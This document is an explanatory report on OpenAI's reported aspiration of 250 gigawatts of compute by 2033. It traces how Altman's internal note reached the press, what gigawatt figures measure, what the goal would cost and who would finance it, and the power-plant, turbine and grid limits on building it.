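# OpenAI's reported aspiration of 250 gigawatts of compute by 2033

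## What Altman told OpenAI staff, and what the gigawatts measure

On September 23, 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, told staff that he wanted the company to have 250 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2033. OpenAI trains and runs its AI models on specialized chips in data centers. The industry calls the capacity of these chips "compute" and measures it by the electric power they draw. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor, or enough to power roughly 750,000 American homes, according to an estimate in The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. OpenAI expected to end 2025 with a little over 2 gigawatts in operation, so reaching Altman's goal would mean growing more than a hundredfold in eight years.

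Altman gave the figure in an internal note to employees, and the public knows of it only because reporters obtained the note. The figure was an aspiration and did not commit OpenAI to anything.

### From Slack to the press

Altman spent part of that Tuesday in Abilene, Texas, showing journalists the flagship site of Stargate, the $500 billion data center venture with Oracle and SoftBank that OpenAI had unveiled in January 2025. He posted the note on Slack the same day. The technology journalist Alex Heath revealed it a day later in his subscription newsletter, *Sources*. *OpenAI is looking for an ads chief* (Heath, 2025) opened with the company's search for an advertising head and covered the note later.

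Sharon Goldman, then a reporter at *Fortune*, read Heath's post after returning from Abilene. Her September 25 article, *I met Sam Altman in Texas* (2025), credits Heath and quotes the note at length. It is the fullest account outside a paywall. On September 29, the technology news site The Information published *Sam Altman Wants 250 Gigawatts of Power. Is That Possible?*, by Gardizy and Amir Efrati (2025), in the first edition of a newsletter on AI infrastructure. The article quotes more lines from the note and puts the cost of the goal at $12.5 trillion.

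Commentators often credit the story to The Information. For instance, *AI: OpenAI's Intimidating AI Compute & Power Plans* (Parekh, 2025) introduces the 250 gigawatts by quoting The Information's article. Heath had published five days before that article appeared.

### What Altman wrote

Altman called the 250 gigawatts OpenAI's "audacious long-term goal." In the message Goldman quoted, he also said OpenAI was "formalizing the industrial compute team" under Peter Hoeschele, who reported to the company's president, Greg Brockman. The team's job was to deliver "massive usable compute as fast as physics allows," enough to take OpenAI to artificial superintelligence, AI that would surpass people in every domain. Altman wanted staff to treat the team as a "new core bet" comparable to research, custom chips or robotics, with freedom to hire and operate in its own way. The team's leadership soon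 changed when Sachin Katti joined from Intel in November 2025 as head of industrial compute, according to a Bloomberg profile summarized in Ben's Bites' *A profile of Sachin Katti*.

Altman wrote that OpenAI had "already invested hundreds of billions of dollars" and that doing the job properly "will cost trillions." He thought the team might be adding "something like a gigawatt per week" in several years, though this would mean having to "completely reimagine how we build compute."

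The lines in Gardizy's newsletter are more combative. "We are in a compute competition against better-resourced companies," Altman told his staff, and "we must maintain our lead." Gardizy took the rivals to be Google and Meta, which can fund data centers from their large existing businesses. He also wrote that getting the servers would mean "activating the full industrial base of the world," from energy and manufacturing to logistics and labor.

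Altman had already made part of this public in *Abundant Intelligence*, an essay on his blog, where he announced that OpenAI wanted a factory able to produce "a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week." The essay was out by September 23, the day of the Slack note, when a blogger called it a "screed" in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman: US needs Abundant Intelligence* (2025). Altman conceded that the plan would be "extremely difficult" to carry out, would take years, and would need new methods in chips, power, construction and robotics. He did not mention 250 gigawatts or 2033 there.

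The 250 gigawatts is a total, while the gigawatt a week is a rate of construction. To go from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 250 at the end of 2033, OpenAI would have to add an average of 31 a year, or 0.6 a week. Nobody expects the pace to be even. If OpenAI added almost nothing at first and then switched to a gigawatt a week, it would need 248 weeks at that rate, so the factory would have to reach full output by about the spring of 2029. If "by 2033" means the start of that year, the date moves up to the spring of 2028. Altman seems to have imagined reaching the total by building a gigawatt a week, although he does not lay out the arithmetic in the published excerpts.

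### Why he wanted so much

AI companies use compute for training, the long computation that produces a model, and for inference, the much smaller computation that answers each question put to the model. Altman cited both in his essay, and the case for each is different.

The case for training rests on the belief, which Gardizy said Altman and his rivals share, that a bigger cluster of chips yields a stronger model. Firms that had once struggled to connect a few thousand chips were by September 2025 connecting 250,000 and hoping for millions. The evidence looked mixed at the time. Gardizy reported that GPT-5 had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3, but that people working for these companies expected significant gains from training on Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. OpenAI went ahead on that expectation. At an infrastructure conference in 2026, Altman said the company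 was using the first Abilene site to train what he thought would be the best model in the world, according to the transcript in Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*.

In public, Altman has emphasized inference most. According to OpenAI's (2025) announcement of a partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia, ChatGPT and the company's other products had more than 700 million weekly users in September 2025. In Abilene, Altman told reporters that everything OpenAI was building, there and elsewhere, still would not meet the demand for ChatGPT alone. A few weeks later, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, he said it was "brutally difficult" to have enough infrastructure for the demand the company was seeing. He called the spending a "company scale bet" and said "we will find out" when asked, in effect, whether it was wise.

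Altman explained the economic reasoning in his 2026 remarks at the conference. OpenAI sells the output of its models by the unit, roughly as a utility sells electricity. When it runs short of compute, it must turn customers away or let prices rise until mostly rich people can pay, or else someone has to ration the supply. Altman disliked all of these options and wanted to "flood the market" instead. In his account more compute also means more revenue for OpenAI, so his argument is not a neutral forecast of what the world needs. But the shortage was more than a sales pitch. People on both sides of the Nvidia relationship told Gardizy that OpenAI's demand for servers had surprised even Nvidia's executives.

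### What a gigawatt of compute is

The 250-gigawatt figure measures computing by electric power. Altman told Goldman in Abilene that at this scale companies like his no longer bother counting GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work). Chip counts are hard to compare because each generation does more than the last, so Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers, has to convert them to a common standard. Its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists the site's capacity as equivalent to about 1,019,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, although the installed chips are newer models. Power is also one of the hardest things for a developer to get, and it limits how many chips a site can run. A large data center used to draw 10 to 50 megawatts (a megawatt is a thousandth of a gigawatt). Developers now pitch single campuses of several gigawatts, and The Information reported that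 people in the business joke about "bragawatts."

Gigawatts are an imperfect measure of compute because the useful work done per gigawatt is not fixed. At the 2026 conference, Altman estimated that the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem had fallen about a thousandfold between o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and GPT-5.4, about 16 months later, though he was unsure of the exact interval. So 250 gigawatts in 2033 would do far more than 250 gigawatts could have done in 2025, and a company that cared only about output might need fewer. Altman did not draw that conclusion, and said demand was growing so fast that he was "hoping for a miracle" in efficiency per watt, to allow more time for construction.

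A gigawatt is also a unit of power, the rate at which electricity flows, whereas energy is the amount that flows over a period. A data center drawing one gigawatt uses 24 gigawatt-hours of energy in a day. Journalists have blurred the distinction. Colvin (2025) wrote in *Fortune* that Altman wanted "250 gigawatts of new electricity," while Denning (2025), in *Altman's AI Power Grab Is Tone Deaf and Infeasible*, wrote of "datacenter capacity" and compared it with a third of peak demand on the US grid. Goldman quoted a goal for capacity, the most power the equipment can draw. The equipment's energy use would depend on how hard OpenAI runs it.

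The 250 gigawatts could mean IT power, which is what the chips and other computing equipment draw, or total facility power, which also includes cooling, lighting and losses in the wiring. Reports on a campus that OpenAI has leased in southern Ohio give two different figures. In August 2026 OpenAI signed 17 leases there with SB Energy, a SoftBank company, for about 8 gigawatts of capacity, with about 10 gigawatts of power infrastructure to supply it, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion*. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, used the larger number. The difference may be cooling and other overhead, or it may include spare generation. If, for illustration, it is all overhead, every 8 gigawatts of computing equipment needs 10 gigawatts of facility power. Then 250 gigawatts of facility power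 would run 200 gigawatts of equipment, and 250 gigawatts of equipment would need about 312 gigawatts of facility power. The difference between the two readings is dozens of times what OpenAI had running in 2025.

The Ohio campus also shows the difference between contracted and operational capacity. Operational capacity is built, powered, filled with chips and in use. OpenAI has signed for those 8 gigawatts, but SB Energy has not yet built the campus, so none of that capacity can be used to train or run a model. OpenAI prefers to call contracted capacity "secured," which could be read as either. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced that the company had passed its target of "securing" 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) stated more plainly that OpenAI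 had signed contracts.

Goldman's article is easy to misread in the same way. She wrote that OpenAI repeatedly cited 10 gigawatts across the Stargate sites by the end of 2025, and in the next paragraph she quoted Altman's forecast of just over 2 gigawatts of operational capacity at the same date. The two figures are compatible only if the 10 gigawatts referred to contracted capacity.

### What the reports leave open

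None of the accounts makes clear whether Altman meant facility power or IT power. Goldman described the industry's measure as the electricity that "the entire fleet of chips consumes," which is close to IT power, but then compared 250 gigawatts with the whole country's generating capacity, which fits facility power better. Gardizy equated the goal with 250 nuclear plants, which also suggests facility power. These are the reporters' interpretations, and Altman may not have had either definition in mind when he chose a round number.

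It is also unclear from the accounts whether the 250 gigawatts would include capacity that OpenAI rents, but it seems likely that Altman was counting all the compute OpenAI could use, whoever owned it. Oracle owns the chips at Abilene and OpenAI uses them, so a count without rented capacity would leave out the company's flagship site. OpenAI was also planning to pay hundreds of billions of dollars to cloud providers, which build data centers and rent out the computing, for sites it had under contract before the note. In July 2026 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that the company could "own, partner, or buy," whichever made most economic sense.

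### Later statements

No public restatement of the 250-gigawatt figure by Altman or OpenAI has turned up.

Altman has, however, repeated the goal of a gigawatt a week. On a livestream in late October 2025, he outlined plans for 30 gigawatts and named a gigawatt a week as his long-term goal, according to Storyboard18's *Sam Altman unveils $1.4 trillion AI expansion plan*, which relied on Reuters. "To be clear, we're not committed to this yet," he said, as quoted in Briefly's *5 interesting quotes from Sam Altman's livestream*, and he called the weekly gigawatt "our aspiration." The next day he posted the aim on X, adding that OpenAI wanted to do it far more cheaply than is possible today, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Add 1 Gigawatt of Compute Per Week*.

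In 2026 OpenAI gave investors compute targets in dollars. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) compares them. Friar's essay that July, which said "The objective is not to build the most infrastructure," was more restrained than anything Altman had written the previous autumn. Altman still talks about construction on an enormous scale. In October 2026 he told the podcast host John Collison that self-replicating data centers were "within grasp" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman: self-replicating data centres are 'within grasp'*). He said AI would control robots that run chip factories, make turbines or solar panels and put up the buildings, "and so we'll try to make a lot of really cheap compute."

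## What 250 gigawatts would cost and who would pay

At 2025 prices, 250 gigawatts of AI data centers would cost about $12.5 trillion. Gardizy based that total on the cost of building a one-gigawatt facility at the time, about $50 billion. The $50 billion figure may have come from inside OpenAI, since the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore also reported it and attributed it to internal estimates.

The $50 billion is the price of a data center, including its chips. Readers could easily mistake it for the price of a nuclear plant because Gardizy compared the goal to 250 nuclear plants just before giving the cost.

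### What a gigawatt costs

In October 2026 the brokerage Bernstein priced a one-gigawatt data center filled with Nvidia's new Rubin chips at $39.5 billion, according to Cailian Press's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026), a Chinese summary of the research. The racks, which are cabinets that hold the chips with their memory and networking gear, cost $26.8 billion. Land and buildings cost $4.5 billion, power equipment $3.2 billion, cooling $1.8 billion, and other mechanical and electrical systems $3.2 billion. A gigawatt needs about 3,557 racks, each with 72 GPUs at roughly $55,000 apiece, so the GPUs cost about $14 billion.

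Without the racks, the same data center costs $12.7 billion, less than a third as much. At that price, which comes from Bernstein's numbers, 250 gigawatts would cost about $3.2 trillion. Some widely quoted figures leave out the racks. The joint venture behind the Abilene site was worth $15 billion for 1.2 gigawatts, or $12.5 billion per gigawatt. Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI industry who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, had to add about $20 billion per gigawatt for GPUs to get a full price. The US Census Bureau's count of spending on data center buildings, which hit a record annual pace of $85 billion in 2026, also omits the servers and racks inside (Downing, 2026, *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace*).

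Chip prices also change quickly. In June 2026 Bernstein estimated that a gigawatt of Rubin capacity would cost $47.3 billion, according to Bu's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨* (2026). Its analysts cut that estimate four months later, partly because they now expected cheaper memory and less storage in each rack. The cut lowers the estimated cost of 250 gigawatts by almost $2 trillion.

### How well $12.5 trillion holds up

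Altman's figures are close to Gardizy's. On the livestream in October 2025, he put the cost of 30 gigawatts at $1.4 trillion (techpartner.news, *Altman touts trillion-dollar AI vision as OpenAI restructures to chase scale*), or about $47 billion per gigawatt. The 10-gigawatt Ohio campus could cost more than $500 billion, according to Udinmwen's *Nvidia could invest $250bn in OpenAI's 10Gw Ohio data center* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was still quoting about $50 billion per gigawatt in October 2026, for everything from the site and its electricity supply to computing equipment and cooling, according to EconoTimes' *Huang Says Telecom Infrastructure Could Support Distributed AI Networks* (2026).

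Huang sells the most expensive part of a data center, and in 2025 Nvidia estimated a cost of $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, while Bernstein calculated $35 billion. Bernstein's analyst thought Nvidia was probably basing its estimate on later, costlier chips, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025).

Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, gives a lower estimate of $41 billion per gigawatt in *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), but much of the gap may come from differing definitions of a gigawatt. He counts total facility power and assumes that every 1.2 gigawatts of it supports 1 gigawatt of IT power, so his estimate is equivalent to $49 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) shows a similar gap, with a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt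 of server power but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. At today's prices, $12.5 trillion is a fair estimate if Altman meant IT power, but $10 trillion or less is more likely if he meant facility power.

| Estimate | Type of power | Cost per gigawatt | Cost of 250 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardizy, 2025 | Not specified | $50 billion | $12.5 trillion |
| Altman's 30-gigawatt plan, from techpartner.news | Not specified | $47 billion | $11.7 trillion |
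| Epoch AI, 2025 | IT | $44 billion | $11.0 trillion |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026 | Total facility | $41 billion | $10.3 trillion |
| Bernstein, Nvidia Rubin chips, from Cailian Press | Total facility | $39.5 billion | $9.9 trillion |
| Bernstein, OpenAI's own chips, from Cailian Press | Total facility | $34.6 billion | $8.7 trillion |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Total facility | $30 billion | $7.5 trillion |

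Altman hopes to pay far less than any of these. His target price for the weekly gigawatt is about $20 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Wants To Get To $1 Trillion a Year in Infrastructure Spend* (2025), which would bring 250 gigawatts down to $5 trillion. Briefly quoted him calling the price aspirational and saying it would apply over the equipment's five-year life. If buildings, power and cooling still cost $12.7 billion of that $20 billion, only $7.3 billion would remain for racks, about a quarter of what Rubin racks cost now. Bernstein estimates that switching to OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeno, would save only about 12 percent of the total, but is less sure of that figure because OpenAI discloses less about its hardware than Nvidia does.

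### Replacing the chips

The chips would need replacing far more often than the buildings, which can last for decades. Google writes off its servers over six years, Amazon over five and Meta over four to five, according to Cailian Press. At Bernstein's prices, the racks for 250 gigawatts would cost $6.7 trillion. For as long as OpenAI kept the capacity running, replacing them would cost about $1.1 trillion a year if they last six years, or $1.7 trillion if they last four. That money would also buy more computing, because each new generation would do more work with the same power. Electricity would cost much less, about $1.3 billion per gigawatt per year even at a fairly high 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

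Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs about $8.5 billion a year, including the initial investment spread over the life of the equipment. At that rate, 250 gigawatts would cost about $2.1 trillion a year. The annual cost per gigawatt rises to about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Epoch assumes that the owner is a large American cloud company that buys its power from the grid. On-site gas turbines would probably add to the cost, and a weaker borrower would pay more interest.

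### Who borrows and who rents

OpenAI would not have to raise the whole $12.5 trillion itself. Usually, a developer or cloud company raises money from shareholders and lenders, builds the data center and rents the capacity to OpenAI on a long contract. OpenAI's payments cover the interest and repay the debt. The construction cost and OpenAI's own spending are therefore different sums, paid by different companies at different times.

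The companies building the data centers are already stretched financially. Oracle planned to raise about $40 billion in debt and equity and expected to spend about $70 billion net on capital projects in its 2027 fiscal year, according to Bao and Zhang's *OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*. CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company that rents capacity to OpenAI, had negative free cash flow of $5.7 billion in one quarter of 2026.

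Lenders to such a project depend on the tenant to keep paying for many years, and OpenAI loses money. One solution is to put a financially stronger company between the lender and OpenAI. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that AI labs in effect use the balance sheets and credit ratings of the big cloud companies. Another is for a supplier to guarantee some of the debt in case the tenant or developer fails to pay. The investment blogger abhcm reports in *The AI Infrastructure Cycle Got an Investment-Grade Rating* that Nvidia has disclosed $3.5 billion of such support. By August 2026, Nvidia was considering as much as $250 billion of backing for the Ohio campus alone. That month, Vincent (2026) also reported in *NVIDIA Pushes the AI Factory From Rack to Asset Class* a $500 billion capital initiative, part of Nvidia's effort to get investors to treat computing as infrastructure.

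Guarantees make loans easier to get by shifting some of the risk to the guarantor. If OpenAI's business faltered, Nvidia could lose a major customer and have to pay that customer's creditors at the same time. Van Nieuwerburgh worries that these structures also make the risks harder for outsiders to see, because much of the debt sits in separate companies set up for each project.

Building a gigawatt a week at $50 billion per gigawatt would cost $2.6 trillion a year. Van Nieuwerburgh cites projections that Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will together invest a little over $800 billion in 2026, exceeding their combined operating cash flow for the first time. He expects the entire United States to complete 183 gigawatts by 2032, with $10.3 trillion of investment over eight years. That would be 3.6 percent of GDP a year, a larger share than the railroad or electrification booms.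 Altman's goal of 250 gigawatts would give OpenAI alone over a third more capacity than Van Nieuwerburgh expects the whole country to build.

Epoch AI is less worried about financing in the near term. Its analysts studied OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which announced $50 billion of infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. They identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing from later disclosures and concluded that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in compute. Lenders will clearly fund an AI lab well beyond its current revenue, but $50 billion pays for only about one gigawatt, so the case is little evidence that they would fund 250. Altman conceded in 2025 that OpenAI had not worked out how to finance its plans, Il Sole 24 Ore reported.

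### What OpenAI plans to spend

OpenAI's budgets stop at 2030 and are far smaller than $12.5 trillion. In February 2026 the company told investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending through 2030. A presentation it prepared in July for a computing deal put the figure at about $856 billion, according to Stan, citing the *Financial Times*. The presentation also projected that revenue would grow from roughly $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. It projected negative free cash flow of $278 billion over 2026–2030, meaning OpenAI expects to spend that much more than its business brings in and must cover the gap with money from investors, lenders or savings.

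The increase from $600 billion to $856 billion may be partly a matter of definition. Stan points out that the February figure covered compute, while the July one covered computing power and infrastructure. Bao and Zhang cite press reports from July and September that put compute spending through 2030 at $750 billion, which supports this reading. The rest of the $856 billion might be other infrastructure, though the larger total may instead come from a newer forecast. Expected cash burn fell from $305 billion in a May projection to $278 billion in July. Stan explains that burn can fall while spending rises because partners finance much of the construction.

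At Epoch's $8.5 billion per gigawatt per year, $856 billion would pay for an average of roughly 20 gigawatts over the five years. Capacity would be higher by the end of the period, perhaps twice the average, but still far below 250 gigawatts.

### Whether OpenAI can afford it

In October 2025, Citi analyst Chris Danely estimated that OpenAI's capital spending would reach $1.3 trillion by 2030, based on $50 billion for each of the 26 gigawatts in its deals with Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD. Citi expected annual revenue of $163 billion by then. Yahoo Finance reported the estimates in *OpenAI Would Have To Spend Over $1 Trillion*, which was reposted on the chip industry forum SemiWiki. Comparing the two figures overstates the burden on OpenAI, because the spending is a five-year total while the revenue is for one year, and other companies would finance much of the construction.

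HSBC estimated that OpenAI would be $207 billion short of the cash it needs, according to *OpenAI won't make money by 2030* (Lichtenberg, 2025). Its analysts modeled $792 billion of cloud and AI infrastructure costs from late 2025 to 2030, including $620 billion in data center rent, and revenue of more than $213 billion in 2030. The shortfall depends heavily on how many users pay. HSBC assumed that OpenAI's products would reach 44 percent of the world's adults, and calculated that raising the share of paying subscribers from 10 to 20 percent could add $194 billion of revenue, nearly enough to cover the shortfall. OpenAI projects far more revenue in 2030 than HSBC or Citi does, at $350 billion, but still expects to burn more cash than the shortfall HSBC estimated.

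Zitron doubted that the customers exist. He priced the 250 gigawatts at about $10 trillion, a third of US economic output in 2024, and predicted that the capacity would serve "demand that never arrives." He noted that Goldman Sachs had put all the world's data centers at about 55 gigawatts, so OpenAI alone would add nearly five times as much. ChatGPT had grown from 700 million to 800 million weekly users in two months, but he thought even that growth did not justify building as if everyone on Earth would use it constantly.

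Altman's answer to how OpenAI would pay is that more compute brings in more revenue, the same argument he made for building so much. He has sometimes been impatient with the question. Lichtenberg recalls that Altman replied "Enough" when a podcast host asked how OpenAI would pay for its commitments.

Sales have grown quickly since then. OpenAI had projected $13 billion of revenue for 2025, and it took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). The company also says its annualized sales to businesses have doubled, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (2026). But the same article reports a quarterly operating loss of $13.5 billion, more than the quarter's sales. OpenAI is on track to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80 percent more than an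 earlier projection, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It has also cut its fundraising target to $20 billion, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026).

So far Zitron has been wrong about demand, at least for the few gigawatts OpenAI has been able to sell. But that doesn't show there would be enough demand for 250 gigawatts. At Epoch's estimate of the annual cost, OpenAI would need more than $2 trillion a year just to pay for that much compute, six times the revenue it hopes to have in 2030.

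## The electricity and chips that 250 gigawatts would need

Equipment drawing 250 gigawatts all year would use 2,190 terawatt-hours of electricity (250 gigawatts times 8,760 hours; a terawatt-hour is a thousand gigawatt-hours). That is about half of what US power plants generate in a year and somewhat more than India uses.

Data centers rarely run at full capacity. At an average load of 80 percent, the total falls to about 1,750 terawatt-hours, and at 60 percent to about 1,310, which is still 30 percent of US generation. If Altman meant only the power for IT equipment, cooling and other overhead could raise the full-load total to about 2,740 terawatt-hours.

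| Yardstick | Approximate size | 250 gigawatts at full load, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| US generating capacity | 1,200 GW | A fifth |
| US peak demand (July 2025) | 760 GW | A third |
| US annual generation | 4,400 TWh | Half |
| India's annual consumption | Just under 2,000 TWh | Slightly more than all of it |

The US fractions differ because the country has far more generating capacity than it uses most of the time. Its plants produce about 500 gigawatts on average. Press accounts often describe Altman's goal as a quarter of US capacity, which would be right if that capacity were 1,000 gigawatts. Ann Davis Vaughan, who writes about energy for The Information, made a similar mistake when she equated a terawatt with all the electricity the US produces today.

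The goal also looks large beside forecasts for the whole industry. An analyst at the credit research firm CreditSights said in Liam Denning's column, reprinted in the Taipei Times, that data centers needed about 30 gigawatts in 2024 and that a broad range of estimates centers on 176 gigawatts by 2035. Vaughan reported that banks such as JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs expect 100 gigawatts or more of AI compute in the US by 2030, while the research institute RAND and others project more than 300. BloombergNEF raised its 2035 forecast for US data centers by nearly 40 percent within a few months. Such unstable forecasts are weak evidence about 2033, but only the highest are large enough to include one company with 250 gigawatts. DeSmog's *Big Tech Joins Big Oil in Ruining Summer* (2026) cites research that data centers worldwide would together rank sixth among countries by electricity use in 2030.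 At full load, OpenAI alone would rank third on today's figures, behind China and the US.

### Denning's case against the goal

Denning, who covers energy for Bloomberg Opinion, thinks the power plants alone make the goal infeasible. He counts only plants that can run on demand, which in practice means gas. Hugh Wynne, a utilities analyst he quotes, says the fastest pace the US had sustained in the previous 15 years was 12.5 gigawatts of new gas plants a year. If builders doubled that pace immediately and kept it up for eight years, they would finish 200 gigawatts, 50 short of the goal. The shortfall would actually be larger, because gas plants don't run at full capacity all the time, so each gigawatt of data center demand needs more than a gigawatt of turbines. Denning puts the turbines' cost at $450 billion, and adds that they would need a vast quantity of gas and that OpenAI's competitors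 want dozens of gigawatts each.

The US has built gas plants at nearly this doubled pace before. It added more than 200 gigawatts in the first decade of the 2000s, as Denning mentions in a warning about overbuilding. Demand then flattened, and much of the independent power industry went bankrupt. Manufacturers remember this, and the three main makers of large, efficient gas turbines initially said they would not expand production much for the AI boom and raised prices instead, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

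The queue for turbines has grown a lot since Denning wrote. GE Vernova, one of the three, had 62 gigawatts of gas turbine orders and reservations at the end of September 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025). By the end of June 2026 it had 116 gigawatts and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026). It now expects at least 130 gigawatts by the end of the year, according to *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (ServerNews, 2026), a Russian report on its third-quarter results. Some of these are reservations that customers have not yet made into firm orders.

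GE Vernova is expanding production to 24 gigawatts a year by 2028, according to Energy Central's *GE Vernova expects to end 2025 with an 80-GW gas turbine backlog*. At that rate it would need more than five years to work through 130 gigawatts, and more than ten to make 250 gigawatts of turbines for OpenAI alone. Data center operators are only about a fifth of its roughly 100 gas equipment customers. OpenAI would have more trouble getting a place in the queue than covering the cost. The average price per kilowatt in 2026 will be almost 50 percent above 2025, ServerNews reports, but even if Denning's whole bill rose as fast, it would reach about $675 billion, or around 5 percent of the $12.5 trillion estimate for the data centers.

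### Delays on the grid

A few months after the note, Vaughan wrote in The Information that Altman looked unlikely to get his 250 gigawatts by 2033 unless nuclear fusion or AI servers in space arrived quickly. She had visited construction sites and found that many of the multigigawatt campuses in the news would not reach full power for years. JPMorgan estimated that US firms had signed deals for 4 gigawatts of AI data centers in 2024 and 9 in 2025. Those 13 gigawatts were about 13 percent of what the banks expected by 2030, and much of that capacity had not been built yet.

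Her examples show that several different problems can delay a site. Oracle had talked of 20 buildings at Abilene, but the Texas grid operator could supply only eight until new transmission lines were built. Transformers were so scarce that an OpenAI manager told her the company had almost considered assembling its own. In Wisconsin, two projects from Microsoft and OpenAI could require the main utility to double its capacity from 5.3 to about 11 gigawatts by the end of the decade. The body overseeing the grid that serves Pennsylvania and Northern Virginia considered 12 proposals for handling demand growth and approved none.

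Data centers are also waiting longer to connect to the grid. In Northern Virginia the wait went from two years to as much as seven, according to Cleanview, and Ohio's largest utility temporarily stopped taking requests.

### Other sources of power

OpenAI's partners have responded by building their own power plants. At least three of the seven US Stargate sites will use on-site gas, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Cleanview counts 6.8 gigawatts of such generation among Stargate developers, more than any other AI company's partners are building. Most of it avoids the seven-year wait for large turbines by using other machines. Crusoe, the developer at Abilene, bought turbines derived from jet engines. Vantage ordered more than 670 piston engines, totaling 2.58 gigawatts, for its site in Shackelford County, Texas. Fuel cells totaling 2.45 gigawatts are planned for the New Mexico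 campus.

These alternatives also have limits. A designer of on-site power systems told Vaughan that by late 2025, makers of small gas turbines had nearly sold out until 2028. The fuel cells still need gas, and in March 2026 New Mexico's land office blocked the pipeline that would have delivered it. On-site power is also expensive. An empty data center building with a grid connection typically costs $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt, while Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of his company's data centers, including gas plants, at $19.2 billion per gigawatt. If that difference held for 250 gigawatts, it would add more than $2 trillion. On-site power has not clearly been faster, either. Cleanview found that Amazon's grid-powered campus for Anthropic in Indiana passed a gigawatt in March 2026, before any OpenAI site did.

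Solar panels and batteries are much easier to get. From February 2025 to July 2026 the US added nearly 89 gigawatts of solar, wind and battery capacity, more than 30 times the growth of fossil fuels and nuclear combined, according to an analysis of government data by the SUN DAY Campaign, a renewable energy group, reported by Common Dreams. That is already more than a gigawatt a week, but a gigawatt of solar panels produces only about a quarter of a gigawatt on average. Supplying 250 gigawatts around the clock would take about 1,000 gigawatts of panels, plus batteries for the nights. At the recent pace, adding that many panels would take 17 years, even if all the new capacity were solar and all of it went to OpenAI.

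In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked the White House science office to speed up construction by setting a national target of 100 gigawatts of new energy capacity a year. Adding a gigawatt of data centers each week would use about half of that, if the new plants could run constantly.

Altman's favorite power source is nuclear, and he has backed both fission and fusion startups. In *Sam Altman's AI empire will devour as much power as New York* (Roytburg, 2025), Andrew Chien, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, said that as far as he knew the US could bring less than a gigawatt of new nuclear power onto the grid before 2030. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell, agreed that nuclear power would not arrive fast enough. Altman's target of 2033 is three years later, but reactors take so long to permit and build that the extra time helps only a little. OpenAI (2025) complained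 in September that the US had no reactors under construction while China had 33.

OpenAI could also build abroad, so comparisons with the US grid alone overstate the difficulty, but 250 gigawatts would strain other grids just as much. The goal equals about half of Europe's all-time peak load (Colvin 2025, *Companies like OpenAI are sucking up power at a historic rate*). A data center in Europe or the Gulf would also compete with US data centers for the same gas turbines, since GE Vernova has gas customers in 25 countries. China builds power plants faster than any other country but is an unlikely host for an American AI company.

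### Using the grid's spare capacity

Varun Sivaram agrees that new power plants cannot be ready in time, but thinks most of the electricity is already available. He is a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations and the founder and chief executive of Emerald AI, a startup that sells the solution he proposes. Nvidia's venture arm has invested in Emerald AI.

Grids have to be big enough for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so most of the time they have capacity to spare. Sivaram told Colvin that a data center could use this spare capacity if it cut its consumption during the peaks, less than 2 percent of the time. Its operator could pause or slow some training jobs and send users' questions to data centers where the grid is under less strain. Emerald AI's software is meant to manage this. The company says that in a trial with Oracle on a hot day in Phoenix, the software reduced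 power use without degrading the computing. Sivaram said the world could meet Altman's goal today if every AI data center worked this way.

Independent evidence supports a smaller claim. A 2025 Duke University analysis, which Denning also cites, found that data centers could effectively free up about 100 gigawatts of existing US capacity by adjusting their use for a few hours a year. That is about 40 percent of Altman's goal, and OpenAI would have to share it with every other company that wants power. Spare capacity elsewhere on the grid doesn't help a site whose local lines are full, as they are at Abilene. Using the spare capacity would also require existing plants to run for more hours and burn more fuel.

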